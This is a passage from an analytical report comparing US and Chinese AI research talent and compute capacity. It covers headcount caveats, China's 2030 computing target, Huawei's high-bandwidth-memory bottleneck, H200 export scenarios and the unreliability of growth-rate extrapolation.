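| OpenAI | 483 | Contributors to GPT-5, including marketing, design and leadership |
| DeepSeek | 356 | Authors of any of seven papers |

Tencent's 992, from Zhang, covers people who publish on any AI subject, while OpenAI's 483 covers people who worked on one model, including some who did no research. The table therefore doesn't show that Tencent has twice as many researchers as OpenAI. DeepSeek's total is cumulative, so it still includes anyone who has left, and it rose by 60% in a year because Hoover added two papers. A payroll figure on a given date would solve these problems only if the company separated researchers from sales and support staff.

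The lists also suggest different levels of dependence on Chinese talent at American laboratories. The Economist found that 15% of the GPT-5 contributors had at least one degree from a Chinese institution, while according to a leaked list, half of the researchers in Meta's new superintelligence laboratory came from China. Among all NeurIPS authors at American institutions, about 35% had a first degree from a Chinese institution. OpenAI's share is probably higher among its researchers alone, since the 483 contributors include marketing staff and others who are less likely to have studied computer science in China.

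### Can researchers be added up?

A headcount gives a first-year doctoral student the same weight as the inventor of a major method, which can have a large effect on the results. MacroPolo (2019) divided papers from NeurIPS 2018 into two levels, and Chinese-born researchers did about 25% of the work in the upper tier but only about 9% in the most elite. An analyst's estimate of China's contribution to "top" research would therefore have depended heavily on which group they used. Those shares are eight years old, but the problem remains whenever one country's researchers are younger than another's.

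Weighting people by citations to their papers is one possible correction. It favours older researchers and popular subjects, and the weights can change without anyone becoming more skilled. The median citation count among DeepSeek's authors rose from 249 to 681 in a year, partly because other researchers cited DeepSeek's recent papers.

Researchers also need chips to test their ideas, so the same person may achieve more in a laboratory with more compute. Dividing each country's share of compute by its share of researchers gives a rough comparison. On the customs estimate given earlier, the United States has 72% of recent AI compute and China about 10%. With Carnegie's workplace shares, the American advantage in compute per researcher is:

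(72 / 34.2) / (10 / 40.6) ≈ 8.5

The ratio falls to about 6 if China is credited with ChinaTalk's estimate of 14%, which includes chips rented abroad. Using Digital Science's headcounts instead of Carnegie's shares raises it to 26. All three figures are calculated as if researchers could use a country's whole stock of chips, although much of it serves customers.

The US advantage in compute per researcher has probably been growing, because China's share of top researchers rose while its share of company-owned compute fell. Compute per researcher in China has still increased, since China's compute has more than doubled every year while its number of NeurIPS authors has grown about 1.6-fold a year.

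Economists often combine two inputs with a formula in which each has a weight. If N is the number of researchers and C is compute, then:

research output = Nᵃ × C¹⁻ᵃ

The weight a lies between 0 and 1 and is larger when people matter more. The United States has 0.84 times as many NeurIPS authors as China and 7.2 times as much compute. If people and compute have equal weight, US research output would be about 2.5 times China's. With a weight of 0.8 on people, the ratio falls to 1.3, and China's output would be larger only if the weight is above about 0.92.

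Nobody has measured that weight well enough to settle the matter. The formula also assumes that researchers in both countries are equally skilled and that people can substitute smoothly for chips. Discovering a more efficient way to use chips may take very little compute, but a team without a large cluster may be unable to test whether it works in the largest models, however many people it employs.

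## What do targets and projections say about when followers could catch up?

None of the main official targets or supply-based forecasts puts China level with the United States in AI compute by 2031. Meeting China's 2030 target would probably leave it with a smaller share of the world total than it has now. The scenario project Europe 2031 forecasts that China's share will rise to about 15% measured in electrical power, which would be about 6.5% measured in computing speed. Predictions of a much faster catch-up come from extending recent growth rates, which is the least reliable method.

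### China's target for 2030

In September 2026 China's industry ministry set a target of 9,800 EFLOPS of intelligent computing power by 2030. The Hangzhou government's *China to invest 3.8 trillion yuan in information infrastructure by 2030* (2026) compares this with the June 2026 level of 2,185 EFLOPS, which makes it a 4.5-fold increase over four and a half years:

(9,800 / 2,185)^(1/4.5) ≈ 1.40, or 40% a year

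The ministry's five-year plan implies a 6.2-fold increase from 1,590 EFLOPS at the end of 2025, or 44% a year. That annual rate is far below the 177% rise in the year to June 2026.

Even so, meeting the target wouldn't mean that China builds more slowly. The total reached 2,592 EFLOPS at the end of September, according to Interfax's Russian-language news report *Китай намерен вчетверо увеличить общую производительность ИИ-систем к 2030 году*. That was 407 more than in June. If China added 407 EFLOPS every quarter until the end of 2030, it would have about 9,500, or 97% of the target. Because the total is already large, building at a constant pace works out to growth of roughly 40% a year.

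The target may also be deliberately easy to reach. China aimed for 300 EFLOPS of computing power of all kinds by 2025, using an older count. It already had 280 EFLOPS a year before the deadline, according to the Chinese Academy of Engineering (2025).

At the H100's 16-bit rating, 9,800 EFLOPS is about 9.9 million H100 equivalents, less than half of what Epoch AI expects Nvidia alone to produce in 2026. China's official total was about 8% of the world's compute at the end of 2025. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* projects that the world's AI capacity, measured in gigawatts, will grow about twelvefold in the five years to 2031. If China's compute grew only sixfold in that time, its share would fall to about 4%, or lower if new chips do more work per watt.

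The plan's spending figures are harder to interpret. The plan projects 3.8 trillion yuan ($566bn) of investment in information infrastructure from 2026 to 2030, barely more than the 3.7 trillion of the previous five years. The total covers mobile and broadband networks as well as data centres, so compute could take a growing share. But in the Rhodium Group forecast mentioned earlier, 13 Chinese companies spend more than 2.1 trillion yuan in 2026 and 2027 alone. The plan's figure includes investment by large internet companies, so it must either count a narrower kind of investment than the forecast does or be too low.

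A separate state plan would put about 2 trillion yuan into a national network of data centres over five years, according to Report's *China to invest about $295 billion in nationwide data center network* (2026), which cites Bloomberg's unnamed sources. The five-year total is about 40% of what four American companies plan to spend in 2026.

### Pledges and campuses elsewhere

Growing by a large multiple can mean adding little compute if the starting point is small. The British government has pledged to expand its public AI compute twentyfold. A country that started with 10,000 H100e would add 190,000 by growing that much, while China has to add about 7.7 million to its June 2026 total to grow 4.5-fold.

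Announcements for the Gulf and India are in gigawatts. The table compares the largest ones that Europe 2031 lists with the world's AI capacity, which was about 30 gigawatts at the start of 2026, and with the 373 gigawatts it projects for 2031.

| | Gigawatts | Share of world capacity, start of 2026 | Share of expected capacity, 2031 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Arab Emirates | 5 | 17% | 1.3% |
| India | 5 | 17% | 1.3% |
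| South Korea | 4 | 13% | 1.1% |
| Saudi Arabia | 3.5 | 12% | 0.9% |
| Europe, existing and announced | 21 | 70% | 5.6% |

The five-gigawatt Emirati campus would hold a sixth of the world's AI capacity if it were complete today, but only about an eightieth by 2031. Most of it has not been built yet. In late 2025 the United States planned to sell the Emirates 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips. Even if each has the computing power of three H100s, together they would be about 3% of what the campus could hold at the current world average of 1.5 kilowatts per H100-equivalent.

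Europe 2031 forecasts that Europe's capacity will rise from about 2 gigawatts at the end of 2026 to almost 21 in 2031, but that its share will end close to the present 5%. France would have 37% of the European total. The forecast is based on a database of announced and existing sites, and assumes that companies will build most of what they have announced. Europe 2031 also describes an ambitious alternative in which Europe reaches 15%, which would take about 56 gigawatts, nearly three times as much as the projects in its database.

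### From memory to chips to compute

Forecasts based on supply estimate how many chips factories can make, rather than what governments have announced they want to build. Huawei is China's largest AI chip designer, so its production is a rough guide to how much compute China can make for itself. In September 2026 Epoch AI estimated that Huawei would produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia that year.

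The scarcest component is high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of memory chips stacked on top of one another and placed beside the processor. American export controls have cut China off from most foreign HBM since the end of 2024. Epoch AI's model works from memory to compute in five steps:

1. CXMT, China's largest memory manufacturer, sets aside part of its production for HBM. This was 5,000 silicon wafers a month at the end of 2025, and the model assumes 30,000 a year later and 100,000 at the end of 2028.
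2. Some of the memory is defective, and a wafer takes about five months to become part of a finished AI chip.
3. Huawei gets 75% of CXMT's HBM in 2026 and 65% in 2028, as other Chinese designers compete for it. It also gets everything from XMC, a much smaller producer.
4. Dividing Huawei's usable memory by the 96 gigabytes in each Ascend 950DT, its newest chip with HBM, gives about 240,000 chips in 2026.
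5. Each 950DT has about half the rated speed of an H100, so these chips provide about 120,000 H100e. Nvidia's expected output is 23 million.

Huawei can make more chips than this because it has other memory. The table gives Epoch AI's estimate of Huawei's 2026 production, with our conversion into H100e.

| Memory used in 2026 | Chips | H100e |
|---|---|---|
| Slower memory, probably Chinese | 750,000 | 380,000 |
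| Foreign HBM stockpiled earlier or smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 | 330,000 |
| Chinese HBM | 240,000 | 120,000 |
| HBM smuggled in 2026 | 80,000 | 40,000 |
| Total | 1.5 million | 870,000 |

Epoch AI's own total is 880,000 H100e. Epoch AI also projects that Huawei will produce about 1% as much compute as Nvidia in 2028, counting only chips with Chinese HBM. On that basis, Huawei is gaining slowly, up from about 0.5% in 2026. The 1% is not comparable with the 4% implied by the 880,000 total, because that total also includes other chips.

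| Nvidia ÷ Huawei, Chinese HBM only | 2026 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Usable HBM | 73 | 11 |
| Compute per gigabyte of memory | 2.7 | 9 |
| Compute produced | About 200 | About 100 |

Multiplying the first two rows gives the third. The memory gap shrinks by a factor of nearly seven, but Nvidia's chips improve faster than Huawei's, which offsets most of that gain. SMIC, which makes Huawei's processors, can't buy the most advanced equipment. Its best process fits 113 million transistors on a square millimetre, about half as many as the process the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC will use for Nvidia's next chips.

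Epoch AI expects Huawei's chips to stay three to four years behind Nvidia's until at least 2030, and Nvidia's chips to go from about 7 times as fast as Huawei's to 17.5 times as fast by 2027. The speed ratio can grow while the lag stays the same because Nvidia is improving faster than it did three or four years ago. Huawei hopes to compensate by stacking two layers of processor circuits, but it does not plan an AI chip of this kind before 2030. Large chips are especially hard to stack. If 70% of phone-sized chips work, about half of two-layer stacks of them will, but only about 1% of two-layer stacks of the largest AI chips will.

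An earlier forecast tests how well this method works. In September 2025, *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025) predicted that Chinese HBM would be enough for only 250,000 to 300,000 Ascend chips in 2026. Epoch AI's estimate a year later was almost the same. But Patel and colleagues expected Huawei to make few chips beyond that without more foreign memory, and the current estimate of its total production is 1.5 million. They were right about the supply of Chinese HBM but underestimated how far Huawei could work around the shortage, mainly by designing a chip for slower memory.

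The same could happen in 2028. Huawei's published plans through 2029 don't include more chips with slower memory, but if the company kept making them, its output would be higher than 1% of Nvidia's. Those chips are better suited to processing the user's text, the early stage of answering a request, than to generating the reply.

McGuire used a simpler method in *China's AI Chip Deficit*, an analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank. He multiplied an assumed number of chips for each company by the chip speeds in its published plans. In his central case, Huawei makes one million chips in 2026 and two million in 2027, and their total computing power falls from under 3% of Nvidia's to 1%. Doubling Huawei's production every year gives 5% in 2025, 4% in 2026 and 2% in 2027. The results resemble Epoch AI's, but both rely on the companies' own plans, so both would be wrong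 if Huawei's chip designs departed unexpectedly from those plans.

Epoch AI made a rough calculation for 2030 that is favourable to China. If Chinese manufacturers increased their HBM production 18-fold from the end of 2026, Huawei could make 12 to 18 million H100e in 2030. That one year's output would exceed the whole stock in China's official target. But it would be only 12% to 18% of Nvidia's expected output in 2028, and Nvidia would have had two more years to grow by 2030.

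To meet the official target, China would have to add much less, about 1.7 million H100e a year from September 2026 to the end of 2030. That is roughly twice Huawei's estimated output for 2026. Other Chinese designers and imports could supply part of that.

### What would three million H200s change?

In December 2025 the American government announced that it would let Nvidia sell the H200 to China. The H200 has about the same arithmetic speed as the H100 but faster memory. McGuire considered what would happen if Nvidia sold China three million of them in 2026 and 4.5 million in 2027. He estimated that the computing power China could make in a year would not match the 2026 sales until 2028 or 2029.

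Epoch AI's later estimates support him. Exports of three million H100e would be more than three times Huawei's expected output for 2026, and Huawei would make only about one million in 2028 if it relied on Chinese HBM alone. The exports would also exceed ChinaTalk's total for China, 2.8 million H100e.

McGuire describes this as a boost of at least two to three years, measured against China's own production. The gain is smaller when measured against the leader. If China started 2026 with the official 1.6 million H100e and added only Huawei's output, it would end the year with about 2.5 million. Three million H200s would raise that to 5.5 million, or 2.2 times as much. The world's AI capacity is growing about 2.2-fold a year, according to Europe 2031, so the exports would reduce China's backward lag by roughly one year.

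McGuire calculated that if four Chinese companies divided the chips equally, each could build a data centre about three times as powerful as the largest then operating. That comparison is now out of date, because each company's 750,000 chips for 2026 would amount to only about two-thirds of Colossus 2.

The three million figure is a scenario assumption, not a forecast of orders. The Brazilian magazine Exame's *China quer quadruplicar capacidade de computação para IA até 2030* (2026) reports that the United States approved limited sales to ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent in early 2026, and that the Chinese government later allowed DeepSeek to buy H200s. Large exports need approval from both governments, but these approvals don't show how many chips arrived. McGuire also uses the analysis to argue for keeping the export controls, and assuming a large sale strengthens that argument.

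### The case for a rising Chinese share

China may not need as much arithmetic speed as these comparisons suggest. Liu Wenqiang, vice-president of a Chinese institute for the information industry, expects 85% of the country's intelligent computing to go to inference by 2030, Interfax reports. Much of that work depends more on fast memory than on arithmetic speed. Measured by memory bandwidth (the rate at which a chip can read its memory), Huawei's output with Chinese HBM rises from 1.4% of Nvidia's in 2026 to 3.2% in 2028. Huawei gains at about the same pace as in H100e, but the gap is smaller. In 2028 Nvidia would produce about 32 times as much as Huawei by bandwidth, compared with about 100 times as much in H100e.

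Domestic chipmaking could also grow faster than Epoch AI expects. Exame cites a report in Nikkei Asia that China makes fewer than 20,000 wafers of advanced processors (presumably per month) and aims for 100,000 within two years and 500,000 by 2030. Even the starting level is in dispute, since Patel and colleagues estimated that SMIC alone would have a capacity of 45,000 a month by the end of 2025. Memory is the bottleneck, so more processor wafers would not help much unless China later makes enough memory to supply millions of larger chips.

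China's strongest advantage is electricity. *US vs China*, an unsigned website, reports that China added about 540 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2025 and the United States about 60. It also cites a Goldman Sachs projection that China will have about 400 gigawatts of spare capacity by 2030. The source is weak, but China would have enough power even if the projection were much too high. At the Horinger data centre's rate of about 2.1 kilowatts per H100e, its entire 2030 target would need about 21 gigawatts. China can therefore run inefficient chips, but extra electricity doesn't give it more of them. Power would help it catch up only if American companies had chips they lacked the electricity to run.

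Rented capacity abroad may matter more, because it lets Chinese companies benefit from Nvidia's growth. ChinaTalk estimates that they rent about 1.0 million H100e, or 5% of the world total. If they kept that 5% while the world's compute grew twelvefold, they would rent more than 12 million H100e in 2031, more than the official target for all of China. McGuire notes that American rules currently allow Chinese companies to rent such chips through the cloud. Changing those rules could remove this capacity much faster than it could close factories in China.

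Europe 2031 forecasts that China's share of world AI capacity will rise from 11.5% to about 15% in 2031. Its estimate for Europe is based on a list of sites, but its estimate for China uses an assumption from unpublished work by the AI Futures Project, the group behind AI 2027, so readers can't check the reasoning behind the 15%.

China's current share is 11.5% in gigawatts but only about 5% in H100e, because Chinese chips use more electricity for the same work. If that ratio stays the same, a 15% share of power in 2031 would be a 6.5% share of computing speed. The forecast also implies much more construction than the official target. Fifteen per cent of 373 gigawatts is about 56 gigawatts, enough for 27 million H100e at Horinger's rate.

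### Which assumptions drive the disagreement?

Some of the forecasts that seem to conflict measure different things:

| Forecast | What it compares | Starting share | Final share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, Chinese HBM only | Huawei's yearly output with Nvidia's | 0.5% in 2026 | 1% in 2028 |
| McGuire, high case | Huawei's yearly output with Nvidia's | 5% in 2025 | 2% in 2027 |
| China's official target | Compute in China with the expected world total | 8% at the end of 2025 | 4% in 2030 |
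| Europe 2031, in gigawatts | China's capacity with the world's | 11.5% in 2026 | 15% in 2031 |
| Europe 2031, converted to H100e | China's compute with the world's | 5% in 2026 | 6.5% in 2031 |

Epoch AI and McGuire compare Huawei's annual production with Nvidia's. Europe 2031 compares the compute that countries have accumulated, including chips that Chinese companies imported. China could therefore have 6.5% of the world's compute even if Huawei produced only 1% as much as Nvidia.

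A main point of disagreement is how well China can get around its shortage of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), through better manufacturing, smuggling or different chip designs. Smuggling alone would not be enough for Huawei to match Nvidia's output. Epoch AI calculates that if Huawei smuggled ten times as much HBM in 2028 as it could get from Chinese suppliers, at a cost of more than $40bn, its output would still be about 11% of Nvidia's.

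The other is how soon the leader's growth slows. Europe 2031 expects the world's yearly growth factor in AI capacity to fall from about 2.2 to 1.25 by 2031, mainly because of a shortage of extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the finest circuits on advanced chips. It assumes that about 700 of these machines will exist by 2031 and calculates that they could produce 390 to 430 gigawatts' worth of AI chips from 2026 onwards if half of their time went to those chips. China can't buy EUV machines, so this shortage would slow its rivals more than its own factories.

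If the world's compute kept growing 3.3-fold a year, it would reach about 7.8 billion H100e by the end of 2030, and China's 9.9 million would be 0.1% of the total instead of 4%. But at today's average power per H100e, that much compute would need nearly 12,000 gigawatts, about 22 times the generating capacity that China reportedly added in 2025. Better chips would reduce the requirement, but probably not by enough to make that growth feasible.

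### Extending last year's growth

Applying the same method to China gives equally implausible results. The table projects China's official total to the end of 2030 in several ways.

| Assumption | EFLOPS, end of 2030 | Million H100e |
|---|---|---|
| 407 EFLOPS added every quarter | 9,500 | 9.6 |
| Official target | 9,800 | 9.9 |
| Growth at the pace of July to September 2026 (98% a year) | 47,000 | 48 |
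| Growth at the rate for the year to September 2026 (146%) | 119,000 | 120 |
| Growth at the rate for the year to June 2026 (177%) | 214,000 | 216 |

All of these projections use official data from the same few months, but the largest is more than 20 times the smallest. Using the September growth rate instead of the June one almost halves the result. At Horinger's rate of electricity use, the compute in the last row would need about 450 gigawatts, more than Europe 2031 projects for the whole world. The 177% growth rate may also include compute that officials had previously missed, in which case compounding it for another four and a half years would repeat that error every year.

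In the investment blog *The Evolving Frontier of Future AI Demand*, itsericding expects demand for AI compute to grow 150% a year in China and 60% in the US, taking China from 6% of world demand in mid-2025 to more than half by the end of the decade. If demand everywhere outside China grew at the American rate, China's share would be about 43% at the end of 2030, or 18% if Chinese demand grew 100% a year instead of 150%. The forecast is also for demand, which can grow much faster than the supply of chips.

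Extrapolation has already failed to predict chip performance. In July 2025 Epoch AI found that the memory bandwidth of Chinese chips had improved by about 24% a year since 2017, compared with 13% for other chips. It noted that if this continued, Chinese chips could match the others as soon as the next generation, although export controls on memory might prevent this. At the time, Nvidia's B200 had 2.5 times the bandwidth of Huawei's 910C. Huawei's next chip with HBM, the 950DT, has a bandwidth of 4 terabytes per second, while Nvidia's Rubin, due in the same half-year, has 22, or 5.5 times as much.

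Forecasts can also be too low. *China's AI compute centers* (Tao, 2025) cites a projection by the market research firm IDC that China would have 2,782 EFLOPS by 2028. The official total was already within 7% of that in September 2026. IDC and the server maker Inspur now expect 10,524 EFLOPS by 2030 (Global Times, *China’s intelligent computing power projected to soar 87.9% in 2026*). Their total for 2025 was about 1,370 EFLOPS, 14% below the official total for that year, so different counting methods may explain part of the earlier forecast's error.

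Supply-based forecasts can be just as wrong, but their errors are easier to trace. When Patel and colleagues underestimated Huawei's production, the mistake was in a specific assumption about slower memory, which later forecasters could correct. A growth rate combines new factories, imports, stockpiles and changes in counting into one number, so it doesn't show when one of them is about to run out. For example, Huawei's stockpile of foreign HBM supported much of its production in 2025, and Epoch AI expects the rest to be used up in 2026.
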